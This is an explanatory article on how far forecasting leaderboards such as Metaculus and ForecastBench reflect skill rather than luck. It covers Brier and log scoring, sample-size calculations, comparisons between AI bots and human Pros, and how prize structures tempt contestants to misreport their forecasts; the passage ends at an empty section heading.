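# Telling forecasting skill from luck on Metaculus and other leaderboards

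## What a forecasting leaderboard measures

Forecasting platforms ask people to put probabilities on future events, such as whether a central bank will cut its rate by June or whether a company will file to go public before the spring. Once the outcome is known, the platform scores each probability against it and turns the scores into a public ranking. Metaculus, which hosts questions on politics, science, economics and AI, is one of the best-known platforms. Much of the research on such rankings comes from tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched in 2011. One of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, picked out the top 2% of its forecasters each season and called them superforecasters. A company called Good Judgment now sells forecasts from people it accredits as superforecasters.

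An employer might hire the user who finishes the year first on a forecasting leaderboard, and a journalist might call that user to ask when AI will automate research. Both assume that the rank reflects an ability the user will still have next year. Part of it probably does, but the rest comes from which questions the user chose, how early and how often they forecast, and how the most uncertain questions happened to resolve.

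Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, distinguish accuracy, performance and skill. Accuracy is how well a single forecast matched the outcome. Performance is what a person achieved in one contest, which can include how actively they took part. Skill is a stable trait that makes some people predictably more accurate than others, and nobody observes it directly. They use the example of one-on-one basketball, where the final score measures performance, but a rematch would almost certainly end differently and a new opponent would change the score again. A leaderboard lists performance, so readers have to infer skill from it, and how good that inference is depends on how the scores work.

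### Scoring one forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a yes/no question. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. If the answer is Yes, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04; if No, it is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. (The Good Judgment Project added up the squared gaps for both answers, so its published figures are twice as large.)

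The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the question resolves Yes and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it resolves No. Higher scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that fails this test, in which the score equals the probability given to the right answer. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly reports 17% expects a score of 0.72, but could expect 0.80 by reporting 5%. Under the log score, the honest forecast has the higher expected score, −0.45 against −0.54.

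In general, someone who believes the probability is p but reports q expects a Brier score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope in q is 2(q − p), so the score is lowest, and therefore best, at q = p. The expected log score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), with slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, where the score is highest. Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe, at least where no prize for finishing first gives them a reason to gamble.

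### Error and luck in the same number

The qualifier "on average" matters a lot there. MacKay (2025) decomposes the Brier score in *Who has the best probabilities?* to show how much. Here X is the outcome (1 or 0), q is the forecast, and p is the true probability, the one a perfectly informed forecaster would give. Nobody knows p in practice, but it helps show what goes into a score.

Because X is either 0 or 1, X² equals X, and so (X − q)² = q² + (1 − 2q)X. Now replace X with p + (X − p) and collect the terms:

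(X − q)² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (1 − 2q)(X − p)

The first term is the uncertainty that even a perfectly informed forecaster can't avoid. The second is error, the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability p. The third is luck, which averages zero because X averages p, but can raise or lower the score on any one question.

If the true probability is 0.5 and a forecaster says 0.6, uncertainty adds 0.25 to the score and error adds 0.01. Luck subtracts 0.1 if the event happens and adds 0.1 if it doesn't, so its standard deviation is 0.1, ten times the contribution from error. The forecaster therefore scores 0.16 or 0.36. A perfect forecaster would say 0.5 and score 0.25 either way, losing to the worse forecaster whenever the event happens, which is half the time.

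Smaller mistakes make the ratio worse because the scoring rule squares errors but not luck. For a five-point miss, the penalty is 0.0025 and luck has a standard deviation of 0.05, twenty times as much. The people near the top of a good leaderboard probably differ from one another by small errors, which are the hardest to detect from scores. Luck shrinks as questions accumulate, but for a ten-point miss it takes a hundred questions to bring its standard deviation down to the size of the penalty.

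The log score has the same problem at even odds. The ten-point miss lowers the score by 0.02 on average, while luck moves it by about 0.2. Near 0% and 100% it behaves quite differently from the Brier score, because the worst possible Brier score is 1 while a log score has no lower limit. *Subpar Forecasting, 2024*, a write-up of a contest scored this way, counted nine forecasts of 0% or 100% from three entrants. Two were wrong, and a single such miss scores minus infinity. Metaculus avoids that by limiting yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, though one miss near those limits can still lower a score substantially.

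If two people forecast a series of near-certain events, one always saying 99% and the other 99.9%, the bolder one gains 0.009 on the other in natural-log score each time an event happens. The first time one doesn't, the bolder forecaster loses 2.3 relative to the other, which wipes out the gains from about 250 correct answers. If 99% is the true probability, there is still a 37% chance that 100 events in a row all happen, which would leave the overconfident forecaster ahead.

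In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus compared AI forecasting programs, or bots, with its Pro Forecasters, whom it pays and chooses for their track record and clear written reasoning. One question asked whether Miami's lowest temperature that December would stay at or above Anchorage's highest. The best bot gave this 12% and the median Pro gave it 86%, and it happened. Metaculus's head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between two participants' log scores, here 100 × ln(0.12/0.86), so the bot lost 196.9 points. Its average deficit over 96 weighted questions was 8.9 points, and about two of those points came from the Miami question if it carried full weight.

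The same bot also had good luck. It gave Nvidia a 3% chance of ending the year as the world's most valuable company, apparently because it put the company's value at $1.2 trillion when the real figure was $3.6 trillion. The Pros had the right figure and said 72%. Nvidia didn't finish first, so the bot gained 124.3 points despite its error.

This doesn't make the log score a bad rule. As MacKay points out, a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt, and overconfidence is a fault in a forecaster. But a large loss can have other causes. In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026*, one entrant reports losing 90 points because the bot didn't know a platform convention about how to read questions.

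### When people answer different questions

Forecasters on an open platform don't all answer the same questions, which makes their raw scores very hard to compare. In MacKay's example, a forecaster in a town where it rains on half of all days, who knows only that frequency, gets a Brier score of 0.25. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who does the same gets 0.09. The second forecaster's lower score looks far better, even though both used the same method.

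Timing also affects scores, since most questions get easier as the deadline approaches. Himmelstein and colleagues found that average accuracy rose steadily over the last twelve weeks of long-running questions. Forecasters can also skip questions that look hard. A Metaculus entrant who writes the blog Entropic Thoughts ranked at the 56th percentile on total score but around the 65th on average score per question, and attributed the gap to rivals skipping the difficult questions.

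One remedy is to standardise each forecaster's Brier score on a question by subtracting the average score of everyone who answered and dividing by the spread. Forecasters are then no longer penalised for taking on hard questions. However, the spread depends on the outcome, so the standardised score is no longer proper. If a large crowd splits evenly between 5%, 10% and 15%, its Brier scores are about nine times more spread out after a Yes than after a No, which makes the penalty for a bad miss on a Yes relatively small. A forecaster who believes 10% would do best by reporting about 1%. Standardised scores are therefore safer for analysing old forecasts than for scoring contestants who know the rule in advance.

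Metaculus uses two scores instead, both built on the log score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. For a yes/no question, it is 100 × (1 + log₂ q), where q is now the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% gets 0, certainty in the right answer gets 100, and the 80% forecast from earlier gets +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The score doesn't adjust for how difficult the questions are. The best bot team's average Baseline score fell from 62 to 29 between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, and Metaculus attributed the drop to its decision to ask more uncertain questions.

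The Peer score does adjust for difficulty. It is 100 times the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on that question. Here is how it works for three people:

| Forecast for Yes | Peer score if Yes | Peer score if No |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +49.0 | −89.6 |
| 60% | +5.9 | +14.4 |
| 40% | −54.9 | +75.2 |

Each column sums to zero, so a hard question can't lower everyone's score at once. Comparing people on the same question also removes much of the luck they share. If an event has a true probability of 10% and two forecasters say 10% and 20%, their Brier scores have standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.18, but the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of only 0.06.

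The forecaster in the middle row gains either way. Forecasting near the centre of a crowd is a good strategy, as the record of the Community Prediction, Metaculus's running median of its users' forecasts, shows. *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus's 2026 report on bots and Pros, puts the Community Prediction's average Peer score at 14.8, enough for a top-ten place in every two-year period since 2016. A user could score well by copying it, so Metaculus hides it for the first part of many tournament questions.

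A Peer score also depends on how good the other forecasters are, so the same forecasts score higher against weak opponents than against strong ones.

A user's rank also depends on how the platform combines scores. Metaculus averages each score over the life of a question and counts the time before a user's first forecast as zero, so early forecasters have more to gain. A user's coverage of a question is the share of its life during which they had a forecast standing. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the Peer Accuracy leaderboard divides a user's total Peer score by their total coverage across questions, or by 30 if that total is below 30. Someone who averages 20 points over 20 fully covered questions therefore gets 400/30, or 13.3. Before 2024 the leaderboard used a plain average with a threshold of 40. The Baseline Accuracy leaderboard sums scores, which favours people who forecast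 a lot.

Metaculus tournaments rank entrants by the weighted sum of their Peer scores, counting a skipped question as zero. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, an entrant that answered 51 of the 297 questions came 41st, although its average score would have put it in the top five. Metaculus defends this method on the fair grounds that a high average on few questions may be luck, but it makes a tournament rank partly a measure of how many questions an entrant answers.

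Item response theory, a method from educational testing, jointly estimates each person's skill, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong forecasters from weak ones. Himmelstein and colleagues found that methods adapted from it and from classical test theory, and adjusted for when people forecast, identified skilled forecasters better than the simpler measures in many earlier studies.

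### ForecastBench and the human baseline

A comparison between two groups depends most on difficulty adjustment when they share no questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, ranks AI systems against superforecasters who made their forecasts in 2024. The AI systems now answer newer questions, so ForecastBench compares the two groups using Brier scores adjusted for the questions' estimated difficulty.

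In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on that scale. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system with named makers to rank above the superforecaster median on questions drawn from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data show no clear difference, but they don't establish that the two are equally accurate.

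Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer. Its *Not So Fast*, published the same month, objects that the human baseline is a snapshot from July 2024 of people working largely alone and barely updating their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which Good Judgment published earlier in the year, objects that the AI systems are answering entirely different questions and that each statistical step used to link the two sets adds uncertainty.

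The second point seems stronger. Giving each question a single difficulty figure assumes that what is hard for people is equally hard for machines, which is doubtful for questions that mostly involve looking up data. The Forecasting Research Institute says its extrapolation from 2024 gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. The complaint about people working alone is weaker because the benchmark uses their median forecast, and the median of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual ones.

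Leaderboard scores may also reflect copying. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price on market questions, and Good Judgment notes that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of 11 August and found none that beat the price after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Parity between them on market questions may mean little more than that both forecast close to the market price.

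A live contest on shared questions avoids most of these difficulties because it has no frozen baseline and no difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment cites Metaculus's contest, where it says the Pros have led "by a large margin." That was true up to 2025. In the spring 2026 season, ten Pros who could read and discuss each other's forecasts beat a team of ten bots by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions. The 95% confidence interval ran from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37, so the gap could not be distinguished from zero.

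## How many resolved questions separate skill from luck

Metaculus says a typical tournament has about 50 questions. That is enough to identify a bad forecaster, but it usually takes hundreds or thousands of resolved questions to tell which of two good forecasters is better.

### Two forecasters, the same questions

Suppose one forecaster says q and another says q′ on a question with true probability p. Subtracting the first Brier score from the second gives

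(X − q′)² − (X − q)² = (q′ − q)(q′ + q − 2X)

The X² terms cancel, leaving the outcome X as the only random quantity on the right. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 2|q′ − q|√(p(1 − p)). When two people nearly agree, luck has little effect on the difference between their scores, but their expected scores are also close.

The standard deviation equals the gap between the two forecasts when p = 0.5 and is smaller at any other p. If the typical (root-mean-square) gap is δ, the average difference over N independent questions therefore has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. MacKay also derives this bound.

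Let Δ be the gap between their expected Brier scores. A test at the 5% level comes out significant when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For statistical power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, Δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. So Δ must equal 2.8 × δ/√N, which gives

N ≈ (2.8 × δ/Δ)²

If a perfect forecaster is compared with one who is always off by 0.10, on questions at even odds, then δ is 0.10, Δ is 0.10² = 0.01, and N is about 780. Against a perfect opponent Δ is always δ², so halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed. Telling the perfect forecaster from one who is off by 0.05 would take about 3,100.

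In practice, both forecasters make mistakes. Suppose one has a probability error of 0.10 and the other 0.15, and their errors are independent. Then δ = √(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.18, while Δ is only 0.15² − 0.10² = 0.0125, and N rises to about 1,600. That figure assumes even odds, the noisiest case. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of p(1 − p) falls from 1/4 to 1/6, and N falls by a third, to about 1,100. N also falls if both people read the same news and err in the same direction. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors would cut the 1,600 to about 900.

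MacKay asks the easier question of how often the worse forecaster finishes ahead. A forecaster with an error of 0.10 still beats the perfect one 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. These rates agree with the formula. At 100 questions, the expected gap of 0.01 equals one standard error, so the perfect forecaster usually wins, but by a significant margin only about 17% of the time. At 400 questions, the perfect forecaster nearly always wins, and the margin is significant about half the time.

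When a short contest produces a significant result, it exaggerates the gap between the forecasters. If two people's forecasts typically differ by 0.1, their average scores over 100 questions must be more than 0.02 apart before MacKay would call equal ability highly implausible. The true gap in the example is 0.01, so a test that correctly picks the perfect forecaster will show a lead at least twice as large as the true one.

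MacKay won his mathematics department's tournament for the 2010 World Cup, which covered 64 matches, by a margin of 0.002. The runner-up submitted probabilities inferred from bookmakers' odds. MacKay's rule of thumb is that a winner needs a margin of more than 0.02 to indicate skill, so he concludes that he probably got lucky. He thinks the rankings of the top 15 to 20 entrants were accurate only to within three to five positions either way.

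Nikos Bosse reached similar answers for the log score in a simulation for Metaculus. He drew 1,000 true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, generated outcomes from them, and created five forecasters by adding random noise to the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale, 94.5% to 99.5% is a much bigger step than 50% to 55%, because the odds rise from about 17:1 to 199:1. The noise had a standard deviation of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1, and at 0.5 the forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. Bosse then compared each noisy forecaster with the perfect one using a paired t-test, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

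Over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and the forecaster with half as much noise beat it about 24% of the time. Over 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant in less than half of the runs.

The earlier derivation carries over to log scores with small changes. If σ is the noise in log odds, the expected loss per question is about σ²p(1 − p)/2 and the standard deviation from luck is about σ√(p(1 − p)). These formulas closely reproduce Bosse's percentages. They also imply that 80% power would require a little over 200 questions for the noisiest forecaster and roughly 800 for the one with half the noise. Both figures are for comparisons with a hypothetical perfect forecaster.

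### Correlated questions count for less

All of these numbers hold only if the questions are independent, which is rare in tournaments on a single theme. In 2024 Metaculus asked, for each of 15 countries, whether it would confirm infections with clade I mpox before 2025. The answers depended largely on whether the virus spread or stayed contained, so someone who guessed that correctly would score well on nearly all 15 questions.

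If the 15 outcomes always matched, the set would carry as much information as one question. Metaculus assumes that related questions fall between this case and full independence, and gives each question in a group of N a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Each question in a group of three gets 0.5, so the group counts as 1.5 questions. By the same formula, the mpox set would count as 3.75, and 64 questions on which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. Metaculus calculates standard errors using the sum of the weights, called the effective number of questions, instead of the raw count.

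The formula is only a convention, and Metaculus acknowledges that the choice is subjective. If every pair of questions in a group has the same correlation r between its score differences, N questions are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. Metaculus's weights match this if r is 0.5 in a group of three and about 0.21 in a group of 15, but there is no particular reason why mpox questions should have a correlation of 0.21. Some correction is still much better than none. If every question in a contest came in a group of 15, the first example would need about 3,100 questions instead of 780.

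Changing the weights or the set of questions can also change ranks a lot. When Metaculus recalculated its bot leaderboard in September 2024, one bot rose from 13th to 6th because its three bad misses on questions about geomagnetic storms now counted together as one and a half questions. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. A third bot ranked 40th among the bots but first when Metaculus compared each bot with the Pros, partly because the Pros hadn't answered a question on which the bot lost 383 points. Metaculus attributes these differences in rank mostly to noise.

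A larger sample doesn't help if the questions that have resolved so far are unrepresentative. In Metaculus's example, a ten-year tournament has 100 questions about whether something will happen before 2034, each with a 20% chance. After a year, about two have resolved, both Yes, because a question can't resolve No until the deadline. A forecaster who gives 50% on every question is then ahead of one who correctly gives 20%, and can expect to stay ahead until the last year. Metaculus avoided this problem in its analysis by counting only questions that had reached their scheduled resolution date.

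### Pros against bots

FutureEval, Metaculus's contest between Pros and bots, has produced one decisive result and two inconclusive ones from similar numbers of questions. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that the Pro team led the bot team by 20.03 points per question over 93 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.41 to 28.63. The interval's width implies that the score difference had a standard deviation of about 42 points per question. With that figure in place of δ, the same formula gives about 35 questions to detect a 20-point gap, well below the 93 used.

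The lead of 1.25 points in spring 2026 was much harder to confirm. Its 95% interval extends 3.62 points to each side, or 1.98 standard errors, so one standard error is about 1.8 points. Multiplying by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18.2 points per question. If the true gap is 1.25 points, then N ≈ (2.8 × 18.2/1.25)², or roughly 1,700 questions. At 99 questions a season, that would take about 17 seasons, during which the bots would change many times.

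The spring result is weak evidence on whether the teams were equal, and Metaculus itself warns that it "should not be confused with a tie." If the Pros were 1.25 points better, a contest of this size would have failed to detect the difference about nine times in ten. It had 80% power only for gaps of about 5 points. Bosse's noisiest forecaster trailed the perfect one by 8 points on the same scale, so a true Pro lead near the top of the interval would matter in practice.

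The Pros also outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions. If each question had been a fair coin toss between the teams, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. But this count ignores the size of each win, and many of the bots' wins were larger. The Pros were probably closer to the truth on most questions, but their average lead remained uncertain.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Pro lead of just 0.26 points the following season, with a p-value of 0.935. The p-value is that high mostly because the estimate happened to land near zero, so it is not strong evidence of parity. Together with the 0.26-point lead, it implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, larger than in spring, and a 95% interval from a Pro lead of about 6.5 points to a bot lead of about 6. The summer data therefore left a wider range of true differences plausible than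 the spring data did, even though the teams' average scores were closer.

Changes between seasons are even harder to measure, because both seasons' estimates are noisy. The fall in the Pros' lead from 1.25 to 0.26 points was not significant (p = 0.784). In the first four seasons, the lead was 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.03 points, but Metaculus could not find a trend, since a constant lead of 15 would also fit. The fall from 20.03 to 1.25, however, was about four standard errors, so the bots almost certainly gained on the Pros between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

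To show that two teams are practically equal, an analyst has to choose a gap small enough to ignore and collect enough data for the whole interval around the observed gap to fit within that margin. With the spring spread and a margin of one point either way, this takes about 1,300 questions even if the observed gap is zero.

### Why 20 questions can still tell people apart

Data from the Good Judgment Project seem to contradict this. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) analysed 515 of the project's forecasters, who worked alone and had each made at least two forecasts on ten or more questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly split each person's questions into two sets of about 21. The correlation between standardised Brier scores on the two sets, known as reliability, was 0.74. If scores on 21 questions were mostly due to luck, the correlation would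 have been far lower.

Reliability was lower in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later IARPA tournament on combining human and machine forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein report 0.36 for 326 volunteers in the first season and 0.54 in the second for 547 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

Reliability depends on how many questions each score covers. The Spearman–Brown formula, from educational testing, predicts how it changes. If a score has reliability r, a score based on k times as many questions has reliability

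kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula treats each score as skill plus luck, with the variance of the luck inversely proportional to the number of questions. In the Good Judgment Project data, luck on a single question has about 7.6 times the variance of skill, so reliability over N questions is N/(N + 7.6). That gives a reliability of about 0.57 for 10 questions, 0.74 for the project's 21.5, and 0.93 for 100.

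This may explain much of the lower figure, 0.36, in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition's first season. Its volunteers answered 14 questions on average, or about seven in each half. Adjusting the figure from seven questions to 21.5 raises it to about 0.63, though the adjustment is crude because some people answered far more questions than others.

The 0.74 probably overstates how well 21 questions measure judgement. A random split can put related questions in both halves, so a lucky hunch about one crisis raises both scores. Effort also contributes to reliability, which was 0.68 for people's first forecasts on each question and 0.83 for their last. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that the last forecast partly reflects how diligently people update. Diligent updating is a stable and useful trait, but a leaderboard can't separate it from good initial judgement. Leaderboard ranks were also less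 correlated between seasons than scores were between these random halves.

Even so, a reliability of 0.74 is compatible with needing 1,600 questions to separate two good forecasters. Skill varied widely among the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, and large differences take fewer questions to detect. By the formula for two forecasters, telling a probability error of 0.10 from one of 0.40 takes only about 60 questions. The correlation also pools comparisons among 515 people, so it can be high while the order of any two neighbours in the ranking remains uncertain. If skill and luck both follow bell curves, that reliability means the higher scorer in a randomly chosen pair is the better forecaster about 83% of the time.

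Suppose a platform keeps only its strongest users, whose skill varies a third as widely, while luck stays the same. The variance of skill falls to a ninth of what it was, which raises the 7.6 in the formula to about 68. Reliability over 21 questions drops from 0.74 to 0.24, and the higher scorer in a random pair is the better forecaster only about 66% of the time. With 100 questions, reliability is still only 0.60, and getting it back to 0.93 would take about 900 questions.

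Tens of questions are therefore enough to sort forecasters whose skill varies widely, but ranking forecasters who are all good takes hundreds or more. The figures below assume independent questions, and the figures for detecting a difference also assume 80% power at the 5% significance level.

| Purpose | Resolved questions needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| Sort a varied crowd into stronger and weaker forecasters | 20 to 100 |
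| Confirm a 20-point lead like the Pros' in mid-2025 | 35 |
| Tell a probability error of 0.10 from one of 0.40 | 60 |
| Tell a perfect forecaster from one who is off by 0.10 | 780 |
| Rank a strong crowd as reliably as 100 questions rank a varied one | 900 |
| Tell a probability error of 0.10 from one of 0.15 | 1,100 to 1,600 |
| Confirm a 1.25-point lead like the Pros' in spring 2026 | 1,700 |

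## Why tournament winners are often not the best forecasters, and how to design for it

The top score in a large tournament is usually lucky, because first place goes to the best combination of skill and luck. Suppose 300 people are equally skilled and luck follows a bell curve. The highest score will on average be about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, and seven or eight people will score above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance when testing one person chosen beforehand. To keep the chance of any false positive among the 300 at 5%, the threshold has to be about 3.6 standard deviations.

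In the spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus couldn't clearly separate any two of the top ten bots in a field of 173. Their average Peer scores ran from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of roughly 2.2. The luckiest of 173 equally good bots would score about 6 points above average, so the leader was almost certainly better than a typical entrant. But if the bots' luck was independent, the 5.7-point gap between first and tenth place would not be significant even for two bots chosen in advance.

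Metaculus gives medals to the top 5% on each leaderboard. It considered 10%, but some forecasters in the top 10% of past contests seemed to have been lucky or to have put in too little effort. The stricter cut-off helps less than it seems to, because 5% of forecasters would get medals even if all of them were equally skilled.

### Aldous's paradox

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found that the best forecaster is not always the most likely winner. He simulated tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and 300 contestants whose probability errors ranged evenly from 0 to 0.3. A contestant with an error of 0.1 was ten percentage points too high or too low on each question, at random.

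In the model, the more accurate of two contestants usually wins. Someone with an error of 0.10 beats someone with an error of 0.15 in 78% of contests, and beats someone with an error of 0.20 in 92%. But in the full field, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate never won.

The best few contestants all forecast very close to the true probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants' forecasts are further from the true probabilities, in different directions. This worsens most of their scores, but a few happen to err toward the actual outcome on most questions, and one of those few wins.

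A rough calculation reproduces the result. A contestant with error e trails a perfect forecaster by e² on average. Over 100 of these questions, luck moves that gap by a standard deviation of about 0.082e. The luckiest of 100 people with similar errors gains 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.205e, and so finishes ahead of the perfect forecaster by

0.205e − e²

This lead is largest at e = 0.10, the error of the 100th most accurate of Aldous's 300 contestants. On the same assumptions, about 33 of the 300 outscore a perfect forecaster in a typical tournament, so a perfect forecaster has almost no chance of coming first.

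The paradox weakens if nobody is close to perfect. When Aldous raised the smallest error in the field from 0 to 0.05, 0.10 and then 0.15, the more accurate contestants soon became more likely to win, though the most accurate still won less often than intuition suggests. This is because, in the formula, the penalty for error grows faster than the luck it adds once the error passes 0.10, so no one benefits from being less accurate if the smallest error in the field is 0.15.

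Aldous's main reservation is that his contestants err independently, whereas real ones read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. A field of 300 is therefore equivalent to a smaller one, but the winner's luck shrinks slowly with the size of the field. The luckiest of 30 equally skilled contestants is still 2.0 standard deviations above average. A consistent bias across questions can also help a less skilled contestant win. Aldous tried a version in which half the contestants always forecast too high and the other half too low. A nearly perfect forecaster tended to win when events happened about as often as expected, but some of the biased contestants did better when events happened more or less often than that.

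In *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup*, Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues (2020) ran a public contest in which 57 entrants forecast all 64 matches. They then treated the winner's probabilities, which came from a statistical model, as the true ones, simulated the matches 100,000 times and rescored everyone's real forecasts, including any errors the entrants shared. The winner came first in only 28% of the simulations. When they treated the runner-up's probabilities as true instead, the runner-up came first in 37%. When they did the same for the third-placed entry, an average of bookmakers' odds, it came first in 6%, probably because many other entrants gave similar forecasts.

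The best forecaster sometimes wins with real forecasts, but usually doesn't. Inácio and colleagues repeatedly drew matches from the original 64 and estimated that, if the winner's probabilities were true, it would need about 576 matches for a 95% chance of coming first. The third-placed entry would need about 1,024 if its own probabilities were true. An English Premier League season has 380 matches. The researchers also tested copying whoever was leading before each match. This strategy finished 40th out of 71 entries, while a plain average of everyone's forecasts finished around 12th.

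### Prizes for the top places

So far we have assumed that everyone reports what they believe. Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting is the best policy for people who want a good score, but not for people who want to come first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two people competing on one question, where one thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening and the other thinks 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports more than 90% and the other stays honest, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

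MacKay faced the opposite problem in the World Cup tournament that he won by 0.002. He was leading with a few games to go, so he gave more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. These almost matched the bookmakers' probabilities, which the runner-up was using, so MacKay was in effect copying his closest rival. This was a sound tactic because the gap between two people's scores can only change on questions where their forecasts differ.

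A contestant who is behind needs forecasts that differ from the leader's, and the easiest way to get them is to give more extreme probabilities than they believe. After the department switched to the log score, some players near the end of a tournament put 100% on one result, were wrong, and finished with a score of minus infinity.

Larger contests have the same problem. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to forecast a US college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

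Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated how much forecasters gain by misreporting their beliefs. In a contest with five questions about quantities and 30 other forecasters, a perfect forecaster who reported honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The gain from distorting one forecast was much smaller once a contest had about ten questions. They also simulated a contest with ten yes/no questions. Skilled forecasters who moved their forecast nearest 50% to 0% or 100% at random did best, while equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly did worse than the unskilled group.

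Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they know. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising it was better not to share.

A title that depends on passing a threshold, such as superforecaster, can distort forecasts in the same way as money. So can the way people present their records. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a forum essay, points out that counting someone's top-ten finishes rewards overconfidence, which lowers scores in the long run but produces more spectacular results in short contests.

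### What organisers can change

Asking more questions reduces both luck and gaming. In the rough calculation above, the error that gives the best chance of winning is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so it falls from 0.10 at 100 questions to 0.05 at 400. The questions have to be reasonably independent, which rules out asking 15 versions of the same one. The main drawback is the effort required. Inácio and colleagues doubt that people would put up with making hundreds of forecasts, though statistical models could make that many.

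Requiring everyone to answer every question removes the advantage of choosing easy ones, but it makes the effort problem worse. Of the 511 people who registered for the World Cup contest, only 57 forecast every match. Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling each gap with the crowd's median forecast instead. That keeps occasional forecasters in the contest, but it no longer rewards people for forecasting before there is a crowd to copy.

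Hiding forecasts until a question closes prevents copying. MacKay concludes that contestants should also submit all their forecasts before the first event, so that nobody can react to the standings. But then nobody can react to news either, so a client who wants current probabilities gets outdated ones. Contestants can also still gamble from the start, as Landgraf's method shows.

Paying everyone in proportion to their score restores the incentive to forecast honestly, but any bonus for passing a threshold undoes it. Witkowski and colleagues explain that organisers rarely pay this way because one large prize attracts more attention and is simpler to hand out than many small payments. Money may not be the main incentive, though. If a high rank leads to a job, contestants will gamble for the rank whatever the payment scheme. Keeping the winners anonymous would prevent that, but employers could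 then not use the contest to identify good forecasters.

Organisers can also choose finalists on one set of questions and test them on another. FutureEval, for example, selects a team of bots on one set and compares it with the Pros on a separate one. If the sets are independent, luck in the first round doesn't carry over to the second, which also has far fewer competitors. Among ten equally skilled forecasters, the top score is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.9 among 300. Splitting 100 questions in half makes each round's standard error 41% larger, but even after allowing for that, the winner's luck falls by about a quarter.

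Publishing confidence intervals requires no extra questions, though it may leave a contest without a clear winner. It also doesn't correct for selection. The winner's interval is centred on a score that was probably lucky, so readers who look only at that interval will still overestimate the winner's skill.

### Questions that resolve early

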